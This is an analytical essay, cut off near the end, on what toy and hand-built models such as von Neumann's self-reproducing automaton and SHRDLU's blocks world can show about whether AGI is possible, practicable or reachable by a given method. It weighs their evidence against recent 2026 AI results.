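# What toy and hand-built computational models can show about the feasibility of artificial general intelligence

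## Toy models, hand-built models and three meanings of feasible

Since the 1940s, researchers and philosophers have built small computational systems, or described them on paper, and used them to argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. Some present a small program that plans, adds numbers or plays several games as proof that AGI can be built, while others conclude that it can't because a small network fails at an easy task. What these demonstrations show depends on what people mean by "can", and on how surprising the demonstration would be if their conclusion were false.

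A toy model is a system that its makers keep small or simple so that they can specify and understand all of it. In a hand-built model, a designer sets the rules or weights directly, whereas most current AI systems learn theirs from data. People often confuse the two ideas because many famous demonstrations were both, but a system can be one without the other. Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that its staff wrote by hand over decades, was hand-built but enormous. A network of a few dozen artificial neurons that learns to add single digits is a toy, but nobody set its weights by hand. A system can also be relatively small without being a toy. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles. That model is far smaller than the leading ones, but nobody can explain what each of its parameters does.

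Definitions of AGI vary, and forecasts vary with them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, separates "minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His co-founder Demis Hassabis requires every cognitive capability people have, up to inventing something like general relativity, in remarks that Marcus (2026) quotes and endorses in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. All of these definitions involve generality, which is the range of different tasks a system can take on, as distinct from how well it does them. For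 example, a pocket calculator has almost no generality, even though it does long division better than anyone.

### Three meanings of feasible

A thing is possible in principle if logic, mathematics and physics do not rule it out, no matter how much time or material it would require. Perfect chess is possible in principle because a lookup table could list the best move for every legal position. There are very roughly 10^44 such positions, so a trillion machines, each filling in a billion entries a second, would need about three quadrillion years to complete the table.

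The table is therefore not practicable, meaning that nobody could build it with the time, memory, energy and data that people could get. A program that beats the world champion is practicable, since engineers built one in the 1990s. It searched ahead through possible moves without coming close to completing the table.

A goal is reachable by a method if people can achieve it by continuing with one named approach. Champion-level chess was reachable by search, because faster and deeper search took chess programs from amateur play to the championship. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made a similar claim about general intelligence. They proposed that a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that manipulates symbols by rules, has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes this sentence as the foundation of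 one style of agent design. As a research plan, it means writing more and better rules. The modern counterpart is to train larger networks on more data, guided by scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, training data and computing. In *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) grants that scale will eventually work, but adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". He accepts that the method can work in principle without claiming that it is practicable.

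Not everyone distinguishes these meanings. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible and put it in the same class as a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023) dissects their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. In their view, the human brain is a complex system, and the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate that system in software. Emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour, which they say mathematics cannot supply for a complex system.

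Rapaport distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". The "Epistemic Cannot" is that no currently known mathematical methods can model complex systems. The "Logical Cannot" is that there cannot be any other methods. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean a logical impossibility, and give as their example the Halting Problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. Mathematicians can prove that no program can do this task, because assuming that one could leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof about brains. Much of their book examines AI projects that they think current techniques cannot complete. They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that leading figures have ruled out a revolution as large as the one required. Rapaport calls that an appeal to authority, and points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not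 have imagined calculus either.

He also thinks they have set the wrong target. Human-level cognition covers a range, and an AGI only has to fall within it, which may not require a perfect copy of anyone's brain. People act on partial models of the world and make mistakes, so it is unclear why a machine should need to do better. Rapaport compares the argument to claiming that a ladder is the only way to reach the moon and that no ladder is long enough. In the terms used above, the argument moves from "unreachable by this method" to "impossible in principle".

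This refutes one argument against AGI, but it doesn't show that anyone can build it. Optimists can make the opposite mistake by understating the gap between what is possible in principle and what is practicable. Rapaport quotes Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, two AGI researchers, who wrote in 2007 that AGI looked quite possible by all known science and was "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one.

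The human brain is a better reason to think general intelligence is possible. It is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by producing an instance of it. Hassabis relies on this proof when he defends his strict definition, arguing that people have made breakthroughs like Einstein's, so some physical system can. Rapaport uses it against Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that language is too complex for machines. He replies that humans manage it, and asks what we have that a machine must lack.

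To argue from the brain to artificial general intelligence, one needs the further premise that an engineered system can do whatever matters in the brain's work. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a machine of any kind. Rapaport treats whether cognition is computable as a research question, and is unconvinced by any argument so far that some part of it is uncomputable. His position seems right on the question of principle. The brain provides almost no evidence about how to build such a system or what it would cost, since evolution left no blueprint.

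### Weights, training and what a network can express

Most current AI systems are neural networks. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, or parameters, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple rule, such as "if negative, output zero". The weights determine what the network computes, so two networks with the same connections between neurons can compute different things.

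Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly making small changes to its weights that reduce its error on examples. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and outputs *w* times its input, and that the correct output for an input of 2 is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* lowers the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from *w* raises it to 1.8, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3. Training a large model adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way.

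A transformer is the neural network design behind current language models. It represents each piece of text as a list of numbers. At every position, an operation called attention scores the positions up to that point for relevance, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes in information from those positions according to the weights. A small network then processes the result. The model repeats these steps over many layers, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next piece of text.

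A function is expressible by a network if some setting of the weights computes it. It is learnable if a general training procedure can find such a setting with a realistic amount of data and computation. A function can be expressible without being learnable, much as a combination lock has a setting that opens it but gives no sign when a guess is close. When a designer sets a transformer's weights by hand so that it adds long numbers, this proves that addition is expressible but doesn't show whether training would find such weights. The same is true of a proof that a design is Turing-complete (able to run any computer program, given enough memory and time).

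### How much a demonstration is worth

The weight of a demonstration depends on its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that a certain method leads to AGI, and then sees a small program, made by that method, play three board games. If the method does lead to AGI, such a program was very likely to turn up, say 95%. But if the method is going to stall years later at something harder, the program was still 90% likely, because board games come early on either path. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and Bayes' rule gives

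(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 0.31.

The demonstration has moved the estimate by about one percentage point. Had a dead-end method produced such a program only 10% of the time, the same calculation would give 80%. The debate should therefore focus on how likely a dead-end method is to produce such a program, a probability enthusiasts seldom state. Leaving it out is the core of the first-step fallacy, the inference from an early, limited success to the success of the whole project. A failed demonstration would have moved the estimate more than the successful one did, from 30% down to about 18%, given a 5% chance of failure if the claim is true and 10% if it is false.

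Claims of impossibility are different. If someone says that no network with fewer than a thousand weights can add ten-digit numbers, they give such a network a probability of zero, so one working example refutes the claim, no matter how confident they were or how small and useless the network is. People can still dispute whether the example really does what was declared impossible, and when the claim uses words like "plan" or "understand", that dispute can go on for decades.

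### Where AI stands in December 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

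Claude had expert guidance. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a "toy setting" and guiding the work to the analogous real case, after which Claude got far ahead. The proof is stronger evidence of extraordinary depth in one field than of generality.

ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on generality. It puts an AI into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the AI has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Each game is a micro-world, a small artificial domain in which everything relevant is listed in advance, though here only the designers have the list. People can solve all the games. When the test appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper. By September, ARC Prize had recorded 62.7%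 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% on a setup that also preserves its reasoning between moves. Faisal reports that in December the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the other, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup.

These scores seem to conflict with Bennett's remark, a year earlier, that models built by scaling up struggle with novelty "and always will". The newer systems may owe their results to more than scale, which shows how hard it is to test a claim about what a method can achieve when the method keeps changing.

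Few people in the field say that AGI has arrived. In September 2026 Legg called such announcements premature and stood by a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On November 25 he raised his estimate to a provisional 65% for "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years; Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) also lists what he found missing in April, including memory and continuous learning from experience. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the dominant approach, wrote in June that AGI would not come this decade. He was writing before the autumn's results, but those results do not meet the standard he shares with Hassabis, which requires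 inventing theories as well as proving conjectures.

Large systems now provide most of the evidence on whether AGI is practicable, and a small program that plays three games adds almost nothing to it. Small models are still useful, mostly for explanation but also for refuting impossibility claims. A large model can succeed without anyone knowing how, and even its output can be hard to understand. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich did not yet understand the Riemann proof. In a toy model, one can trace each step, remove a part and see what stops working. Showing that the same part does the same job in a system a billion times larger requires evidence from the larger system.

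## Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself, and answered by designing one that could. He presented the idea in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949 and began a detailed version in 1952, but left the manuscript unfinished. After his death the logician Arthur Burks corrected the manuscript's errors, completed the design and published it with the lectures as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). Von Neumann's automaton is probably the best example of a toy construction that settled a question about what is possible in principle.

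### The belief that machines can only make simpler machines

Von Neumann noticed that it seems obvious both that things can produce others at least as complicated as themselves and that they can't. Living things reproduce, and over the course of evolution simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants. A machine tool, however, is more complicated than the parts people make with it, and a general argument suggests that the same is true of every machine. To build another machine, an automaton (a machine that runs by fixed rules) must contain a complete description of it and the equipment to carry out that description. The automaton should therefore be more complicated than anything it builds, and complexity should fall with each generation. Anyone who accepted this argument would have had a reason to doubt that organisms are machines.

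Von Neumann thought biology could not resolve the conflict because nobody understood organisms well enough. He proposed studying "automata which we know completely because we made them", even if they existed only on paper.

### How the machine copies itself

In the 1949 version, the machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. There are about a dozen kinds, including rigid girders, muscles that contract, organs that weld or cut, and simple logic elements. The machine has three components:

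- The constructor, A, takes a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts. The description is a chain of girders that serves as a tape.
- The copier, B, duplicates any tape without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order.

The tape φ(X) describes a machine X. When A + B + C receives φ(X), the controller first has the copier turn it into two identical tapes. The constructor then builds X from one tape, using it up. Finally, the controller attaches the other tape to X and releases the pair, X + φ(X).

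Now let X be A + B + C. The machine (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) then produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), an exact copy of itself. If the copier makes one more tape, the parent keeps one too and can reproduce again. Von Neumann pointed out that this isn't circular, because he had defined the three components to work for any X before choosing an X that contains them.

The machine uses its tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. If it used the tape only as instructions, the tape would have to describe itself as well as the rest of the machine, which leads to an infinite regress. In von Neumann's later coding, a description of a machine that fills a rectangle of *n* cells takes up at least 2*n* + 12 cells of tape. A machine of 1,000 cells therefore needs a tape of at least 2,012 cells. Describing the machine and that tape together, 3,012 cells in all, would take at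 least 6,036 cells, and each longer tape would need a still longer one to describe it. Von Neumann's tape avoids this by describing only A + B + C. The copier makes the offspring's tape by copying the marks one by one, so it can copy a tape of any length without getting larger.

The machine builds its copy from a description on a tape rather than by inspecting its own body. To inspect a part, it would have to send a signal into that part and observe the reaction, and in a working machine the signal could set off changes elsewhere. The tape stays inactive while the machine reads it, which avoids this problem. Von Neumann also suspected that direct self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes.

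For the detailed version, he followed a suggestion by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and replaced the floating parts with an endless grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, the same rule determines every cell's new state from only its current state and those of its four neighbours. One state is blank, sixteen carry pulses in a particular direction, four combine or split pulses, and eight are stages that a blank cell passes through before becoming something else.

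A machine in this world is a pattern of cells. To build another, it extends an arm into a blank region and sends pulses along it that change blank cells into the required states, two rows at a time. It then writes a copy of the tape next to the new pattern and sends a pulse to start the new machine.

The same scheme can produce offspring more complicated than the parent. Burks shows that if the tape describes the parent plus a Turing-complete computer, the parent builds both and attaches a copy of the tape, so the offspring can also reproduce. This mattered to von Neumann, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, because he wanted machines that could do arbitrary useful tasks besides reproducing. He also considered random changes to the tape. A change in the description of A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile, but a change in the description of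 an additional device passes to later generations, like an inherited mutation.

### Running the design on a computer

Nobody ran a complete version for decades. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation in 1995, using 32 states instead of the original 29 to make the design more compact. William Buckley published a 29-state version in 2008, and in 2012 he and Adam Goucher produced a much smaller 32-state version.

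| Designers | States per cell | Cells in the machine | Cells in the tape | Steps to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobili and Pesavento, 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63 billion |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 | 180 million |

When Nobili and Pesavento published their machine, they had not seen it reproduce. At 1,000 steps a second, the first copy would have taken two years. Better simulation software has since cut this to a few minutes on a desktop computer.

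Much smaller patterns can reproduce if they don't have to build anything else. In 1984 Christopher Langton designed a loop of 86 cells that copies itself in 151 steps, and in 1989 John Byl designed one of 12 cells that takes 25 steps. These loops don't refute the belief that von Neumann was attacking, because they can't make a machine more complicated than themselves. Von Neumann had recognized that copying alone was too weak a test, since a growing crystal also reproduces by any naive definition. He suggested that genuine self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations.

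### What the automaton proved

The automaton shows that self-reproduction can be purely mechanical. Every step follows from a fixed rule about neighbouring cells, so the process needs no vital force or other extra ingredient. The automaton also shows that a machine can build something more complicated than itself.

Von Neumann's automaton does not show that anyone could build a self-reproducing factory. His first design ignored fuel and energy, and assumed that suitable parts were already floating nearby. The grid design leaves out even more, since "building" there only means changing the state of existing cells. A real factory would have to find, refine and shape its materials. Von Neumann admitted that by taking the parts for granted he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half.

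The automaton also does not show how life arose, because reproduction starts from a complete machine and von Neumann did not explain how the first one could form. Most random changes destroy the grid versions, so they are poorly suited to evolution.

The design turned out to resemble what happens in living cells, which use DNA both as instructions for making proteins and as something to copy. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, in *Who Needs Genomes?*, call the design strikingly prescient. The separation of description and builder was not obvious at the time. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's complaint that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had confused the two in 1944. But it took laboratory work to establish that cells reproduce in this way, since the automaton could only show that something might.

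### What philosophers say about such models

Philosophers of science call an account of how something could come about a how-possibly explanation, and an account of what actually caused it a how-actually explanation. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, argue that toy models can give both kinds of understanding. A model of the Sun and one planet ignores the rest of the solar system, but it can help explain how the Earth actually moves because it is based on Newtonian mechanics, a well-confirmed theory. Other toy models are "autonomous", meaning that they are not based on such a theory, and some of these are best read as showing only how something is possible.

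Their main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups of agents start at random positions on a grid, and an agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours belong to its own group. The two groups soon separate into blocks, even though every agent would prefer a mixed city. The model shows that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, but it can't show that mild preferences segregated Chicago, because it omits income, education and many other factors that could have mattered there.

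Von Neumann's automaton also provides a how-possibly explanation, in two versions. The scheme of constructor, copier and controller makes self-reproduction understandable because it is simple enough to keep in mind. The 29-state pattern is far too intricate for that, but it proves that the scheme has no hidden gap.

Biologists also use models to check arguments. *Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) describes proof-of-concept models, which state the assumptions of a verbal argument mathematically and test whether its conclusion follows. For example, biologists long assumed that altruism would evolve more easily if animals stayed near their birthplace, because their neighbours would then tend to be relatives. Taylor used a simple model to show that competition with relatives exactly cancels the benefit of living near them. Taylor needed no field data to find the flaw.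 Von Neumann found a similar flaw in the argument that a builder must be more complicated than its product. The builder does need a complete description of the product, but a small copier can pass on a description of any size.

Servedio and colleagues also distinguish critical assumptions, which are integral to the hypothesis, from logistical ones, which keep the model manageable. The endless grid and its perfect clock are logistical assumptions. A critical assumption is that the basic parts cannot already do what the model is meant to explain. Von Neumann warned that if you choose parts that are too large and capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". The warning applies equally to AI programs. If a program's basic operations include "recognise the object" or "choose a sensible plan", its designer has assumed the difficult part.

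Some philosophers doubt that we can learn anything about the world from a model tied to no real system. Defenders of such models say that a credible one can at least make us less confident that something is impossible. In *No Learning from Minimal Models*, Fumagalli (2015) objects that these defenders never explain which features of the model let us learn from it. He argues that we learn about a real system only if we add information or assumptions about that system. He develops this argument with examples from economics and biology in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*.

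Fumagalli's objection seems right about Schelling's model and Chicago. It has less force against von Neumann's automaton, because the belief that the automaton refuted was about machines in general. The only added assumption is that a pattern following fixed rules on a grid counts as a machine. The objection matters again when the question is about a factory instead of a grid, because the answer then depends on facts about materials and energy.

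### When a toy can prove that something is possible

Von Neumann's argument worked because it met three conditions:

- There was a definite claim that something is impossible.
- The model satisfied every condition of that claim, without building the answer into its parts.
- The model had the disputed property itself, and not merely something that resembles it or tends to come before it.

The belief that machines cannot reproduce themselves was definite and allowed no exceptions. Von Neumann's automaton is a pattern on a grid of cells, and no single cell can build a machine. When the pattern reproduces, there are two patterns where there was one, so the automaton actually has the disputed property. If the dispute had been about whether a steel machine can make another steel machine, the pattern would only have represented one doing so.

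A toy demonstration of AGI could meet the first two conditions. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that AGI is impossible is definite enough to refute, and a programmer can avoid building the answer into the parts. But a toy does not have general intelligence, and the dispute is about whether the method behind it would extend to everything people do.

A possible exception is a short learning program that becomes generally intelligent through experience. Running such a program successfully would prove AGI possible, but the generally intelligent system would be the trained one, including everything it had learned, and it would probably be neither small nor fully understood. Before training, the short program would prove AGI possible only if someone could show from its rules that it would succeed. Von Neumann could do this for self-reproduction because he could define a copy exactly and trace each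 step towards it. Nobody has a comparable way to derive the full range of human cognitive abilities from a program's text.

Toy models can still refute narrower claims that people use as premises in arguments against AGI. Von Neumann's automaton refutes the premise that a machine can never produce anything more complicated than itself. It does not show whether a program can become more intelligent than its author, since a machine can have more parts than its builder without being more intelligent. Similarly, a transformer with hand-set weights that can run any program refutes a claim about what transformers can express, but an ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory.

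## SHRDLU and the blocks world

Toy demonstrations of understanding are harder to judge than von Neumann's automaton, because a toy can have a little understanding, whereas a machine either copies itself or doesn't. The most famous is SHRDLU, a program that converses in typed English about blocks on a table. Terry Winograd wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between about 1968 and 1971. It grew out of his doctoral thesis, *Procedures as a representation for data in a computer program* (1970), which Seymour Papert supervised.

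SHRDLU's table existed only inside the computer, which displayed it on a television screen along with a robot arm, a box, five blocks and three pyramids. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a sample conversation with 44 typed lines of commands, questions and statements. SHRDLU took 10 or 15 seconds on average to respond to each. It could also learn new words. When the user defined a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, the program could check whether there were any steeples on the table and then build one.

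### From a sentence to an action

One of the commands, "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box," has two readings. Either the pyramid is already on a block and has to go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid has to go on top of it. A person would resolve the ambiguity by looking at the table, and SHRDLU resolved it in much the same way.

The program kept a database of simple facts, such as that B1 is a block, that B1 is red and that B1 supports B2. Its grammar consisted of small programs, one for each kind of phrase. The program for noun phrases first parsed "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description of one object. Before parsing continued, other programs checked whether this reading made sense. The word "the" implies that a particular object exists, so they searched the database for a blue pyramid on a block. They found none, so the parser used "the blue pyramid"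 as the description instead and read "on the block in the box" as a place.

SHRDLU then translated the sentence into a procedure in a programming language called PLANNER. In plain English, and somewhat simplified, the procedure is:

1. Find an object X that is a pyramid and is blue.
2. Find an object Y that is a block and is in the box.
3. Make Y support X.

PLANNER looked for X and Y by trying one object after another. If an object failed a later test, PLANNER went back to the most recent choice and tried something else. To put X on Y, it called further procedures, which found a free space on the block, moved the hand to the pyramid, gripped it, carried it across and let go. The program then printed "OK".

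Each word in the dictionary also had an attached program, so its meaning could vary with the sentence. For example, "Pick up the big red block" made the hand grasp the block and rise, while "Pick up all of your toys" would have made it pack everything into the box.

### How SHRDLU explained what it had done

SHRDLU could answer questions about its own actions because it kept a record of its goals. Suppose the hand was holding B2 and the user asked for B1. The goal of grasping B1 led to the goal of getting rid of B2, which led to the goal of putting B2 on the table, which led to a movement of the hand. To answer a "why" question, the program went one step up this chain. If the user asked why it had put B2 on the table, the answer was "to get rid of it", and if the user asked why again, the answer was "to grasp B1". For a "how" question, it listed the goals one step down.

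In the sample conversation, the user asks why SHRDLU picked up a green pyramid, then asks why again after each answer. SHRDLU replies that it did so to get rid of the pyramid, then to clear a red cube, then to put that cube on a large green one, then to build the stack the user had ordered, and finally "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO". Winograd's technical report, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, credits the program with "a simple model of its own mentality".

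The explanations were accurate, since the recorded goals were the ones that had guided the hand, but they did not go very deep. When the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, SHRDLU printed "I DON'T KNOW", because there was no example on the table. The user then told it to stack two pyramids, and it tried and failed. Its procedures determined what it could stack, but the part that answered questions could not inspect them.

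### Why MIT built micro-worlds

A program needs facts as well as grammar to understand language. In one of Winograd's examples, Sam and Bill hope to take some girls to a film, but "they" have no money. We know who "they" are because we know who usually pays. Nobody could give a program all the facts that people bring to a conversation, so Winograd chose a tiny world of blocks, where the program could have all the relevant ones and he could study how grammar, meaning and reasoning work together.

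Marvin Minsky and Papert, who led AI research at MIT, wanted to build a whole collection of micro-worlds. Minsky and Papert (1970) devoted a section to them in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a request to the US military's research agency. They described a micro-world as a kind of fairyland, so simplified that almost any statement about it would be false of the real world. They hoped to learn how to use what was suggestive in these worlds without being misled by what was false. Physicists use frictionless surfaces in a similar way. By 1973 the laboratory planned to improve SHRDLU's problem-solving and to move on to understanding stories and to vision outside the blocks world, according to the contents of *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*.

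Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s and became the best-known critic of AI, remembered the mood of the time in a lecture, *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998). People hoped to duplicate human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds, and Minsky expected AI research to solve the problem within a generation. The argument behind this hope has two premises and a conclusion:

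1. SHRDLU understands language in a small world.
2. Larger worlds differ from that world only in size.
3. So by adding worlds and joining them up, researchers can extend machine understanding until it covers everything people understand.

Winograd doesn't argue this in his 1973 chapter, and he put "understands" in quotation marks when he applied it to the program. But the reasoning is common. In *Android Linguistics*, Donahue (2021) finds an assumption throughout the history of AI that researchers can perfect separate human behaviours in the laboratory and one day assemble them into an artificial human.

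The claim that SHRDLU understands language in its small world is defensible if "understands" means it usually interprets a sentence correctly and acts on it. It is much harder to defend the claim that larger worlds differ from it only in size.

### Do larger worlds differ only in size?

Size alone can cause trouble. Suppose that each block can support at most one other block, and that it makes no difference where on the table a stack stands. Two blocks then have three arrangements: side by side, the first on the second, or the second on the first. The number grows quickly:

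| Blocks | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 501 |
| 8 | 394,353 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 |
| 20 | about 330 billion billion |

A computer that examined a billion arrangements a second would need about 10,000 years to examine every arrangement of 20 blocks. The number of arrangements grows far faster than the number of blocks, a problem called a combinatorial explosion. The mathematician James Lighthill made it central to his 1973 report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, after which British funding for the field fell sharply. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 paper by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, quotes Lighthill blaming much of the disappointment with AI on a "failure to recognize the implications of the 'combinatorial explosion'". The problem also affects a program's store of knowledge, because the number of ways to combine the items in it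 grows far faster than the store itself.

Researchers at MIT knew this. Papert (1968) used the same arithmetic in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* to ridicule the idea that a checkers program could examine every line of play 20 moves deep. With only five legal moves at each turn, there are 5^20 lines, or about 95 trillion, which would take three years to examine at a microsecond each.

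A task with many possible arrangements can still be easy if there is a shortcut. To turn any arrangement of blocks into any other, a program can first put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so 20 blocks need at most 40 moves. SHRDLU also worked from goals and never listed all the arrangements. But this shortcut depends on facts about blocks, such as the table having room for all of them, and doesn't help with chess or a child's birthday. If a programmer has to find new shortcuts for every new world, then building a larger program requires new discoveries as well as more code.

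The other difficulty is that nobody can list in advance which facts will be relevant. In the early 1970s Eugene Charniak, also at MIT, tried to write a program to answer questions about children's stories. In one of his stories, which Dreyfus retells, Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and will make her "take it back". A four-year-old knows that "it" is the new kite, although the kite mentioned last is the one Jack already has.

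A programmer could add the rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but it doesn't hold for dollar bills, marbles or cookies. Those exceptions have exceptions too, since someone may already have too many marbles. It is also unclear where the rule belongs, because it isn't specifically about birthdays, shops or toys. The blocks world doesn't have this problem, because its designer decided at the start what there was to know.

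Combining micro-worlds makes the problem harder. To understand the kite story, a program has to know how birthdays, shopping, toys and friendship affect each other. A hundred micro-worlds would have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations are irrelevant to any given story, but the program would need a way to tell which ones matter.

Winograd saw the same difficulty in his own program. In the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke," "it" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, but the bottle if they have just asked for the furniture polish. To work this out, a listener has to know about tools, polish and spilled drinks, and guess why the speaker is mentioning the accident. SHRDLU was built on the assumption that people ask questions to get information they lack, and it kept a crude record of what the user had already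 said. Winograd admitted that its methods "touch only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge".

Dreyfus and Dreyfus think no number of micro-worlds could add up to common sense. The world of business or theatre makes sense only to people who already share an everyday background of purposes, skills and practices. On their view, these worlds elaborate that background, so nobody can build the background out of them. They suggest that common sense may consist mostly of skill. A child who plays with water for years learns how it behaves in thousands of typical situations, and may never have anything like a theory of water. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, says they are attacking the assumption that reality consists of independent elements that fit together by rules.

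This seems to me a matter on which the critics were right about the method and wrong about the machines.

Current language models easily interpret the kite story and the Coke sentences, though nobody listed the relevant facts for them. They learned what they needed from enormous amounts of text. Dreyfus and Dreyfus allowed for this possibility in 1988, when they argued that neural networks were again a viable approach. But in the 1960s Hubert Dreyfus had claimed, in a passage that Papert quotes, that no digital computer could produce intelligent behaviour. That claim was too strong, since language models run on digital computers.

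### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation in the 1950s and then became one of its sharpest critics. In 1960 he gave an example that he thought no program could translate reliably. A boy is looking for his toy box and finally finds it; "the box was in the pen". To understand "pen" here, the reader has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that a translation program would need a universal encyclopaedia, which he dismissed as hopeless.

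He also criticised how AI researchers argued from their early results, a criticism Dreyfus popularised as the first-step fallacy. Calling an early success a "first step" assumes that there is a path to the goal and that the success lies on it. Someone who climbs a hill gets closer to the sky but will never reach it by climbing. There may be an obstacle further on that nobody has noticed, and if the path doesn't lead to the goal, the early success wasn't progress towards it.

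A second version, also commonly credited to Bar-Hillel, concerns how much work remains. Getting from nothing to a poor performance is usually much easier than getting from a poor performance to a good one, so even a researcher who has chosen the right method may be wildly wrong about how long it will take.

Papert wrote his reply to a report by Dreyfus in January 1968, before SHRDLU was finished. Dreyfus had written the report for the RAND Corporation, which released it over the objections of Newell and Simon, as Brey recounts. Dreyfus had argued that AI showed a pattern of early success followed by stagnation, and that computers were near the limit of what they could do. Papert argued at length that the report was incompetent. He was also somewhat pleased that an MIT chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press.

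Papert's main defence against the charge of self-deception was that researchers treat a limited success as an indication of how to go forward. Early experiments are meant to reveal where the difficulties are. The Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk lasted twelve seconds, but its duration is a poor measure of their achievement, because their real contribution was a way for the pilot to control an unstable aircraft. Spectators could not see that, and Papert thought Dreyfus was similarly unable to see what computer programs had contributed.

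He also argued that the experiments were far too small for their failures to mean much. If intelligence depends on a great deal of knowledge, then "a little intelligence is not intelligence at all but stupidity", and nobody should expect one programmer with limited computer time to produce it. Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier:

- Turing barriers are things that no finite machine can do.
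- Theory barriers come from what researchers don't yet know.
- Economic barriers come from a lack of money and computing power.
- People barriers come from a shortage of talented researchers.

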